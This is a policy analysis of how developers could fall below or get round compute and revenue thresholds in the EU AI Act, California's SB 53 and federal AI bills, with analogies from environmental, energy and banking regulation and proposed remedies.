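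Under the one-third test, a model can exceed the EU's compute threshold without any company clearly having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another independently adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.15 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below it, and the second added only 28% of the original compute. If three companies in a row each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, they would more than double the original compute without any of them adding as much as one-third.

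SB 53 has a similar problem, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that each developer uses. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's model of 9 × 10^25 hasn't used 10^26 itself, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26. A court could count the original run toward the second company's total, but that is a less natural reading of the law.

When the modifier doesn't know the original model's total compute and can't estimate it, the Commission's rule sets a stricter limit of a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original model secretly took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third of its total would be 4 × 10^25, so the developer's secrecy makes the limit for modifiers 12 times lower.

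The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test, which it described as mainly forward-looking. The test is also a poor guide to some dangers, because removing a model's safety training can take very little compute.

### More computation when people use the model

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. Answering a question with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 times as much computation as answering it with 100 tokens. For the student model with 100 billion parameters, each 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would use 10^26 operations in 50 days, none of which would count as training.

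Leaving out the compute spent using a model is partly a practical choice. When training starts, a developer can't know how long customers will want the model to think, so it couldn't calculate a total that included use. But two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

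Under the Commission's rules, a developer that privately saves a model's long answers and uses them to train its next model must count the compute that produced them.

### What stopping short costs

A developer that plans to use slightly more than 10^26 operations can also simply end the run early. The company with the trillion-parameter model could stop after 16.5 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which would reduce its total from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25.

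Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its *loss*, and a lower loss is better. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The rest, called reducible loss, falls as compute rises, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15). Stopping early therefore multiplies it by

(1.2 × 10^26 / 9.9 × 10^25)^0.15 ≈ 1.03.

The reducible loss is about 3% higher, and the total loss rises by less than that. In return, the company gets back 17.5% of the computing time it had set aside.

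The exponent of 0.15 is illustrative. It is derived from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. They found that one part of reducible loss shrinks as the number of parameters grows, with an exponent of 0.34, and another shrinks as the number of tokens grows, with an exponent of 0.28. If a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the combined exponent is (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

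The largest model in that work used well under a hundredth of 10^26 operations, so applying the result here is a big extrapolation. However, the answer isn't very sensitive to the exponent. The increase would be 1.9% with an exponent of 0.1 and 3.9% with an exponent of 0.2.

Better algorithms would soon make up for the shorter run. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same result to about a sixth each year. At that rate, recovering a factor of 1.2/0.99 takes ln(1.21) / ln(6) ≈ 0.107 years, or about 39 days.

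The cost rises quickly for larger runs.

| Planned run | Rise in reducible loss from stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 | Progress needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3% | 39 days |
| 2 × 10^26 | 11% | 143 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 27% | 330 days |
| 10^27 | 41% | 471 days |

As with factories and hog farms, shrinking a training run to avoid the threshold makes sense only if the run would have been just above it. A company that planned to use 10^27 operations would fall more than a year behind, which is a very long delay to accept to avoid a transparency report. Even a 39-day delay may be too long, because rivals that complete their runs also benefit from better algorithms and keep their lead.

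The sixfold rate may also be too high for a company that keeps its training runs the same size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, so some measured progress depends on companies using more compute as well as better methods. If efficiency only tripled each year at a fixed size, making up for the shorter run would take 64 days.

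### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, made it much clearer that frontier models can fall below the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

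According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so if the figures had covered only the original runs, some of these models might still have been above the legal threshold.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so Anthropic probably didn't have to publish one for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Under that requirement, any safety information it published about those models was voluntary.

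Incident reporting has the same limit. Every kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 involves a frontier model, so a developer wouldn't have to report losing control of a model below the threshold, even if someone died as a result. The EU's duties start at a lower threshold and would normally cover a Claude model on the EU market that was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

Anthropic is very likely still covered. A developer needs only one model trained with more than 10^26 operations to be a frontier developer, and "most" suggests that at least one Claude model passed that threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did. Anthropic would then need a safety framework, but the duties for individual models would apply only to its largest ones.

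Compute also explains less of recent progress than the thresholds imply. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after their original training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better original training result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different data.

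Kaplan attributes gains like these largely to reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on original training alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, moving work to a stage the limit doesn't count. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting reinforcement learning in its compute total, but the Sonnet scores suggest that the total can still miss large differences in capability.

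A single training run also costs little compared with the company's total spending on computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. With the chips from the earlier example of short training runs, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, which aren't counted in a model's compute total.

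### Overtaken or gamed?

The disclosure suggests that Anthropic did not keep its models small to avoid SB 53, though it could clearly have afforded larger runs. A company that wanted to escape the threshold would stop just below it. Anthropic used "considerably less" than 10^26, as one would expect if it chose the size of its runs for other reasons, such as the cost of running the finished model.

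Since June, Anthropic has also recommended a stricter threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently. Anthropic would have little reason to propose this if it were gaming the old threshold.

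Efficiency growth is a simpler explanation. At the sixfold rate, a developer that needed 10^26 operations to reach a given level of capability in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would have needed only about 1.9 × 10^25 by December. Models can therefore fall below a fixed threshold without the developer trying to avoid it.

Lowering the threshold works much better when progress has made it outdated than when companies are gaming it, though the public loses the same information in both cases. A lower threshold would bring models that progress had moved below the old one back under the law, whereas companies that were gaming the old number could gather just below the new one. Even in the first case, the fix would be temporary, because efficiency that grows sixfold a year increases tenfold in about 15 months. A threshold of 10^25 adopted in January 2027 could therefore be about as outdated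 by spring 2028 as 10^26 was when it was replaced.

A lower threshold also covers more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure, which suggests that counts based on outside estimates of compute may be too high.

California will have to consider the question soon because its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

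According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. KQED instead attributed this to the law's narrow definition of an incident. Both explanations could be true, but McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' compute totals, so it is unclear how much compute OpenAI's models used.

### Looking for bunching in Epoch AI's data

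Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which runs to about mid-2025, allows a limited check for bunching. It contains 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 operations in training, and gives a specific compute figure for 25 of them.

Six of the 25 models are between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, the range a developer could most easily avoid. This is mild evidence that developers are not gaming the EU's threshold. But several of the six came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and one of them, Inflection-2.5, may be below the threshold. Epoch AI first calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for it, then raised the figure because the model outperformed its predecessor.

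The list leaves out models that Epoch AI believes to be below 10^25, so it can't show whether suspiciously many fall just under that threshold. Epoch AI does mention that Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 for its video model Movie Gen. Meta wasn't avoiding the EU's threshold in general, though, since it used 3.8 × 10^25 for its language model Llama 3.1 in the same year.

There is no cluster just below 10^26 either. The highest estimate below that threshold is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. Only Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, are estimated to exceed the threshold. All of these models came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve only as a baseline for later ones.

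Newer data would be of limited help because there are so few models. If 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, about three would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 by chance. Researchers would need to find at least seven there, more than twice as many, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Dharmapala could detect a much smaller excess among listed companies because there were over a thousand observations just below the threshold.

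Uncertain estimates make it much harder to detect developers stopping just below the threshold. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. A model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations could easily be estimated at 4.3 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model in the narrow range just below the threshold has only about a 9% chance of being estimated within that range. If twelve developers stopped there on purpose, only about one of their models would be estimated to fall there. Epoch AI also thought 22 models were below 10^25 operations but couldn't confidently rule out that they were above it.

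The Commission has better data for half of the test, because developers that notify it must report their compute to two significant figures. Over several years, it could check for a shortage of models just above 10^25, but it gets no such notices from developers that stay below that threshold. California's transparency reports don't have to include a compute total.

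## Splitting an activity or a company into smaller parts

A compute threshold applies to each model separately, and a revenue threshold to each company or group. A business above a threshold can sometimes get below it by splitting into two smaller businesses, without giving up any of its work.

Splitting can therefore appeal to firms that would not shrink. In the earlier factory example, the 130-ton plant found it cheaper to spend $50,000 a year obeying the rule than to shrink to 100 tons. If the owner could register the plant as two 65-ton plants for $20,000 a year in legal and accounting fees, splitting would be the cheapest choice, and pollution would stay at 130 tons.

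A business of size S needs ⌈S/T⌉ parts to keep each part within a threshold T, where the brackets again mean rounding up. If each extra part costs c and obeying the rule costs F, splitting pays when

(⌈S/T⌉ − 1) × c < F.

Unlike the loss from shrinking, the cost of splitting rises only in steps. A 190-ton plant could split as cheaply as a 110-ton one.

### Forests and bogs in Ireland

A 1985 EU directive required governments to assess projects before approving them if their nature, size or location made significant environmental effects likely. Governments could set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland required an assessment of new forests above 70 hectares, peat extraction above 50 hectares and land reclamation above 100 hectares.

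Ireland also had an aggregation rule for forests, which counted a new planting together with any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. A developer therefore could not plant 60 hectares one spring and 60 more next door the following spring without an assessment. But two developers could still avoid an assessment by planting 60 hectares each, and a single developer could avoid one by waiting until the three years had passed.

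The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's highest court, the CJEU, over these thresholds. *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) describes how landowners had cleared 59 new sites, covering 256 hectares in total, in the Burren, a limestone region with rare plants and many archaeological remains. The average site was just over four hectares, far below the threshold, and none had been assessed. Nobody had ever assessed an Irish peat project either, although at least 49 companies produced peat and machines had greatly increased how much small producers could dig.

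Ireland objected that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court answered that the Commission did not need to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules and the directive was meant to prevent damage. It ruled that Ireland should have made sure that developers could not defeat the directive by splitting projects.

The judgment establishes a gap in the law, but it is weak evidence that developers split projects on purpose. The 59 clearings in the Burren look more like the work of many separate landowners than one project that a developer divided, though the damage to the limestone was the same in either case.

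### Wind farms a mile apart

In the United States, a 1978 law known as PURPA requires utilities to buy power from small renewable producers. A producer qualifies only if its capacity, together with that of other facilities "at the same site", is at most 80 megawatts. Larger producers don't get this benefit, so developers gain by staying within the limit.

Congress left it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to define a site. In 1980 FERC decided that facilities with the same owner and energy source were at separate sites if they were more than a mile apart. A developer who wanted a 240-megawatt wind farm could build three 80-megawatt groups of turbines a little over a mile apart, and each group could qualify separately.

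The groups could even share equipment. In a case about one wind developer, FERC measured the mile between the turbines and ignored the shared cables and grid connection, according to the law firm Stoel Rives. FERC also held that the rule was a safe harbour, so nobody could challenge facilities more than a mile apart by showing they were really one project.

FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements Implementation Issues* (2020) changed the rule. Utilities and Idaho's officials had complained that developers were placing facilities just over a mile apart to avoid the limit. Solar companies replied that there was no evidence of gaming, and the developer sPower asked how anyone could circumvent a clear rule by complying with it. FERC conceded that circumvention "may not be an everyday occurrence" but considered it likely enough to justify a change. The order gives no count of divided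 wind farms, so it is better evidence that the loophole was known than of how often developers used it.

| Distance between facilities with the same or affiliated owners | Rule from 1980 | Rule since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site | Same site |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Separate sites | Separate sites, unless a challenger proves otherwise |
| Ten miles or more | Separate sites | Separate sites |

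In the middle range, FERC now weighs a long list of facts, such as whether the facilities share control systems, permits, leases or transformers, and whether the same company built them within 12 months. Developers objected that many of these facts have innocent explanations. Separate facilities may use the same maintenance firm because the region has only a few, and neighbours often share a grid connection to save money.

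A developer can still put its facilities beyond challenge by placing them ten miles apart, but FERC has raised c in the formula. The 240-megawatt farm would need two gaps of ten miles instead of two of just over one, which makes shared cables much more expensive.

Dividing ownership is still the easier way for developers to keep their facilities from being counted together. FERC never adds together facilities with unaffiliated owners, however close they are. The utility NorthWestern warned that developers structure their companies to avoid counting as affiliates, citing one facility that holds only a 5% voting interest in another but shares its cables and grid application. FERC can catch the most obvious cases because it can treat two companies as affiliates if they are unlikely to bargain with each other as unrelated companies would.

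### Swaps without a guarantee

Large American banks used the boundary between parent and subsidiary in a similar way. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced new rules for swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, issued guidance that extended many of these rules to a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. At the time, parents guaranteed nearly all of their foreign affiliates' swaps.

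The banks then removed the guarantees. Levinson's *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (2015) reports a lawyer's estimate that the five largest had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. American banks' recorded monthly trading in euro interest rate swaps between dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but through London affiliates whose trades the data now counted as European.

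If a London affiliate failed, its clients could no longer legally demand payment from its New York parent. But much of the risk stayed with the parent, which still owned the affiliate and would suffer from its collapse. The affiliate could also pass risk to its parent through a mirror-image swap. If it lost $10 million to a client, it would collect $10 million from the parent.

Clients who expected the parent to abandon its affiliate should have demanded better terms, but investors told Levinson that prices hardly changed. This suggests that clients still expected the parent to pay, although some may have lacked the bargaining power to demand better terms. JP Morgan, for example, told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

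The banks also made the change because European trading venues were turning away American banks to avoid CFTC oversight, and because foreign clients did not want to follow two sets of rules. *Summer Reading* (2015), a reply from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, adds that any swap with an American client still had to comply with Dodd-Frank.

These reasons explain trades with foreign clients better than trades between American banks. Dan Berkovitz, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020) that American banks commonly traded with each other through foreign subsidiaries. He cited data showing that some American banks booked over 10% of their swaps with other banks this way, and in some cases nearly 50%.

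There is also some direct evidence of motive. A former bank official told Levinson that in 2012 Edward Rosen, the banks' lead lobbyist, asked clients on a call what would happen "if you just stop guaranteeing these transactions". Rosen said the idea came up only after the CFTC had published its final guidance. Either way, the banks dropped guarantees soon after the CFTC made its rule depend on them.

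CFTC chairman Timothy Massad proposed a different test. A foreign unit would have to follow CFTC rules if its results appeared in its American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*. The parent could no longer avoid the rules by deleting a word from a contract, because accounting rules require consolidation wherever a parent has a controlling financial interest.

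In May 2016 the CFTC adopted this test for the collateral that dealers must set aside, and in October it proposed using the test to decide who must register as a dealer. It never adopted that proposal. In July 2020 it voted 3 to 2 for a rule that defined a guarantee as a legal right to collect from the guarantor, according to *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules, But How Much Has Changed?* (2020), a memo from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm where Rosen worked.

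The 2020 rule also created a category for foreign subsidiaries that pose significant risks to their parents. The CFTC expected "few, if any" companies to fall into this category, partly because it excluded those that banking regulators already supervised. Berkovitz pointed out that the size test applies to each subsidiary separately, so a bank can set up another subsidiary when one nears the limit. The majority considered the narrower definition of a guarantee more workable, but Berkovitz noted that the wider one had been in force for seven years and that the CFTC offered no evidence that banks had struggled to apply it.

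### What an aggregation rule has to test

A regulator needs a reason to add parts together and treat them as one. The Irish, wind farm and swap rules suggest three tests.

| Test | Question | How a firm can pass it while the parts stay joined |
|---|---|---|
| Common control | Does the same person make the decisions for both parts? | Sell shares until no one has a controlling stake, and keep influence through contracts |
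| Common purpose | Do the parts belong to one plan? | Sign separate contracts, use different lenders and leave more than a year between stages |
| Closeness | Are the parts near each other in place or time? | Leave a gap slightly longer than the rule requires |

How a rule combines its tests matters as much as which tests it contains. Ireland added forests together only if they had the same applicant, adjoined each other and fell within three years. When a rule joins its tests with "and" in this way, a developer can avoid being counted together by failing whichever test is easiest to fail. Joining them with "or" prevents this but also groups unrelated projects, such as those of two farmers who happen to plant neighbouring fields in the same year. Since 2020, FERC has weighed many facts together for facilities in the middle range, which makes the rule harder to evade but also harder for an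 honest developer to predict.

The right test also depends on the purpose of the threshold. Draining a bog does the same damage whether one company does it or ten, so the test there should depend more on how close the sites are than on who owns them. If a revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, the test should depend mainly on who controls the company, because a small subsidiary of a rich group doesn't need the exemption.

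In SB 53, the California Legislature defined an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries. Because the definition sets no minimum percentage of shares, courts can find control in an unusual contract, but companies are less sure which entities count as affiliates.

### A laboratory with billions of dollars and no revenue

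Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In July 2026 it had no revenue and no plans to sell products soon, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

SSI is well funded. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) cites an estimate that SSI had raised $7 billion before Nvidia invested, and press reports that Nvidia put in $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, $7 billion would pay for 50 training runs of that size.

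None of this money is revenue, so SSI cannot be a large frontier developer under SB 53 on its own. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI. If Nvidia paid $5 billion for new shares in a company worth $30 billion, the value that 智东西 gives for 2025, it would own about 14%, which would not normally give it control.

SSI has not disclosed whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it has, California law imposes only the basic duties on it. SSI would not have to produce a safety framework or the summaries of risks from internal use, which matter most for a company that does not release its models.

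SSI announced its plan 15 months before California passed SB 53, which strongly suggests that it did not choose this structure to escape the law. When SSI made the announcement, the state was debating SB 1047, whose coverage depended on compute and, after an amendment, training cost (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Having no sales would not have helped a company avoid that bill.

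SSI still benefits from the gap, at least for now. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that the company might soon reveal a product. Large enough sales would eventually subject it to the fuller duties.

### A research company and a sales company

Suppose a business trains frontier models and sells $2 billion of access to them each year. It then reorganises into ResearchCo, which trains the models, and SalesCo, which sells access to them under an exclusive licence and pays ResearchCo 20% of sales.

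If the same parent owns both companies, they are affiliates under SB 53. SalesCo's revenue therefore counts toward ResearchCo's total, and ResearchCo remains a large frontier developer.

If unrelated investors own SalesCo, ResearchCo's revenue is only the $400 million in licence fees. It is still a frontier developer, but its revenue is below the $500 million threshold. SalesCo has $2 billion in revenue but hasn't trained any models, so it isn't a frontier developer. The customers use the same models as before, but California doesn't require either company to have a safety framework.

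Making SalesCo truly independent is expensive because ResearchCo's owners give up $1.6 billion a year in sales to other people, who could later bargain for a better deal. The owners would want protection, such as a veto over SalesCo's budget or a right to buy it back cheaply, but each of these terms gives a court a reason to find that ResearchCo controls SalesCo. The split costs little only if the companies remain connected, in which case it may not avoid oversight.

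An investigator could also use this to distinguish a company arranged to avoid a law from one like SSI, which never had a sales business to remove. A company would look much more like the banks that deleted their guarantees if it moved its sales to a new firm shortly before a law took effect, kept the same staff and offices, and could not explain the cost of the move without mentioning the law.

### Two companies and one training run

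Two companies could also share a training run. Suppose each has $300 million in revenue and contributes 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is above the 10^26 threshold, but each company's contribution is below it.

SB 53 covers a developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). If two partners each supply half the compute for one model, both have arguably done that. But the law counts each developer's own compute, so each partner could claim to have used only half the total. A court might answer that each partner used the other's chips as well as its own, since both planned to train the whole model.

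The partners could instead form a joint company to carry out the whole run. That company would clearly be a frontier developer, but it might have no revenue. If one partner owned 51%, the law would add that partner's $300 million, which is still too little to trigger the fuller duties. If each owned half, a court could find that neither partner controls the company, or that both do. The fuller duties would apply only if both did, because the total would then be $600 million.

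No AI company is publicly known to have shared a run for this reason. The motive is weak because each partner would have to show a rival some of its most valuable methods to avoid duties that many developers already meet voluntarily. Companies short of chips might share a run anyway, so the law should say whose run it is.

### A $50 million floor in the federal draft

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would widen the gap for companies without revenue. The draft keeps the states' $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million. The state laws set no minimum revenue for frontier developers.

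Under the draft, a laboratory with no revenue would therefore not have to publish a transparency report or report critical incidents, even if it had trained the largest model in the world. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper expects this to include the three state frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). So the laboratory could have fewer duties than it has today.

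The revenue floor makes sense for a start-up with little money, but revenue is a poor measure of how much money a company has. Few companies can train a model with 10^26 operations on a small budget, so the compute threshold already excludes most of the firms the floor is meant to protect.

### Regulating companies by what they spend on research

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, propose a trigger that would probably suit these cases better. They would regulate large AI companies as a whole, much as the United States regulates banks. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

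They argue that many risks concern the company more than any single model. A spy could steal an algorithm, an employee could sabotage the security systems, or hundreds of small models could together do things that none could do alone. A rule for companies also avoids disputes about when a modified model counts as new, because the company would report regularly on everything it trains and uses.

The table applies the state, federal and Carnegie triggers to three illustrative companies or pairs of companies. It assumes each case involves a model above 10^26 operations.

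| Case | SB 53's fuller duties | Federal draft | Carnegie trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion on research | No | Not a frontier developer | Covered |
| Independent ResearchCo with $400 million in fees that spends $1.5 billion on research | No, unless it and SalesCo are affiliates | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Two partners that each earn $300 million and spend $600 million on research | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered, unless the rule adds their spending |

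Spending is harder to avoid than revenue because a developer must spend to make progress. The words "plans to" also cover a fast-growing company in the year it expands, while SB 53 covers it only from the year after its revenue exceeds the threshold.

One objection is that a company could divide its research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which they offer only as an illustration, doesn't mention affiliates. They reply that American law already has ways to deal with such splitting. Courts can "pierce the veil" and treat a company and its owner as one, labour law can treat closely linked firms as a single employer, and banking regulators test for common control. They also expect attempts to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

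The swaps case supports only part of that reply. A split may be easy to detect when the industry is small, but someone still has to be willing to act on it. The evasion, if that is the right word, was obvious. It involved only a handful of banks, and the CFTC was receiving reports of it by early 2014. Yet the rule the CFTC adopted six years later left most of the gap open.

A company could also report less research spending without doing less research, by recording chips as equipment for serving customers or having a partner supply computing power free of charge. A statute would need to specify how to value donated computing power and how to divide the cost of chips used for both research and serving customers.

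Another objection is that a spending threshold misses capable developers with smaller budgets. At $140 million per run, a company that spent $900 million a year could afford six runs of 10^26 operations and remain exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies. They argue that the leading developers would still need rules of their own, since new risks are likely to appear among them first.

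## Rules that close the gaps, and what they cost

Companies can eventually plan around almost any single number, including research spending. Regulators have closed some gaps by measuring better. They average a bank's size over the quarter, count affiliates together and count compute cumulatively. Under EPA's turbine rule, a turbine that stays too long loses its temporary status for its whole stay. Other remedies are based on a company's purpose or the activity itself, and most of them are more burdensome.

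### Banning the arrangement itself

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. They add together a customer's deposits on the same day, but a customer with $18,000 could once avoid the report by depositing half on Monday and half on Tuesday. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as *structuring*, to split deposits in order to avoid the report. Depositing $9,000 twice for any other reason is still legal.

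This is a severe *anti-avoidance rule*, a rule that removes the benefit of an arrangement made to escape a duty. It works well against splitting and retiming because it applies however the customer spaces the deposits.

The purpose is hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the customer knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later that year. The change made structuring easier to punish, but it also raised the risk of punishing the wrong people. In 2013 the IRS, the tax authority, seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who kept deposits small because the shop's insurance covered only $10,000 in cash. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 structuring investigations in 2017 and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

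None of the four enacted AI laws appears to forbid companies to structure their activity to avoid the rules. EU legislators had already written such a ban into the 2022 Digital Markets Act, which forbids large online platforms to divide their services to stay below its user thresholds. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let courts ignore the boundaries between affiliated companies that had arranged their structure to avoid liability, but SB 53 has no such clause.

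An AI version would need to treat splitting a training run differently from shrinking one. If two companies divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to stay below the threshold, the public gets the same model with fewer safeguards. A company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 has trained a slightly weaker model, and it would be odd to make that an offence because the company wanted to avoid the requirements. A ban limited to splitting would be easier to defend, though companies would quickly learn not to write down their reasons, which would make intent hard to prove.

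### Designating cases below the line

A *designation power* lets a regulator apply a rule to a case that the rule's threshold misses. A company that stays just under the threshold then can't be sure the rule won't apply to it.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

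The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act. Apple's tablet software, iPadOS, had too few users to meet the thresholds, but the Commission designated it in April 2024, partly because so many businesses depended on it. The investigation took almost eight months, which is tolerable for software people use for years, but many frontier models are out of date within that time. The AI Act doesn't require such a long investigation, so the Commission could move faster under it.

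American regulators had less success. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators place financial companies that weren't banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four, including the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned its designation, partly because the council hadn't considered what it would cost the company. By the end of 2018 none of the four was still on the list. (One of them, GE Capital, got off it by selling most of its business, which was arguably a success for the regulators.)

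The state AI laws give nobody the power to change their thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier developers, would give a Commerce Department official that power. Under the July text, the official must take better algorithms into account, which are the main reason to lower the thresholds, but may only increase them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill, like SB 53, would not cover them, and the official could only widen that gap.

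Designation also can't bring in a model that the law doesn't cover. If courts decide that a model used only inside a company is not on the EU market, the Commission can't use Article 51 to designate it.

### Registering exempt activity

Registration leaves an exemption in place but requires anyone who uses it to identify themselves. A company can still relabel its work or keep a model in-house, but officials learn who is doing so.

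When Congress tightened the rules for investment advisers in 2010, it exempted those who advise only venture capital funds and those who manage less than $150 million in private funds in the United States. Most of them still have to file a short yearly report with the SEC about their owners, funds and disciplinary history. The SEC calls them *exempt reporting advisers*. It can examine their records but doesn't do so routinely. Several thousand firms now file, so the SEC knows who they are and what funds they advise.

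Family offices such as Archegos don't have to file even this form. After Archegos collapsed, a House bill would have made large family offices report, but Congress didn't pass it. The form probably wouldn't have prevented the losses, because it doesn't cover individual positions, such as the swaps that caused them.

New York's disclosure statement is the nearest equivalent in AI law, since developing or operating a frontier model in the state is enough to require one. The July FRONTIER Act would create a public federal register, but only for the larger developers it covers, most of which officials already know about. The register would be more useful if it covered every company above the compute threshold. Filling in a form with the size of its largest training run, whether staff use the model and an emergency contact might take a company 20 hours a year.

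The main drawback of registration may be that it creates false confidence. Bernard Madoff's firm had been on the SEC's ordinary register of advisers for about two years when its fraud collapsed in 2008.

### Duties that rise in steps

A single large jump in duties gives companies a strong reason to stay below the threshold. Legislators can divide it into smaller jumps, and the factory example in the section on size thresholds shows the benefit.

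In that example, a rule costing $50,000 led factories to shrink if their best size was up to 20 tons above the threshold. Suppose the regulator instead imposes a quarter of the duties, costing $12,500, at each of four widely spaced thresholds, and that one factory has its best size at each ton. Factories now shrink if their best size is up to √(2 × 12,500 / 250) = 10 tons above any of the thresholds.

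| | One step of $50,000 | Four steps of $12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Range above each threshold where factories shrink | 20 tons | 10 tons |
| Factories that shrink | 20 | 40 |
| Average reduction per factory | 10 tons | 5 tons |
| Total reduction | 200 tons | 200 tons |
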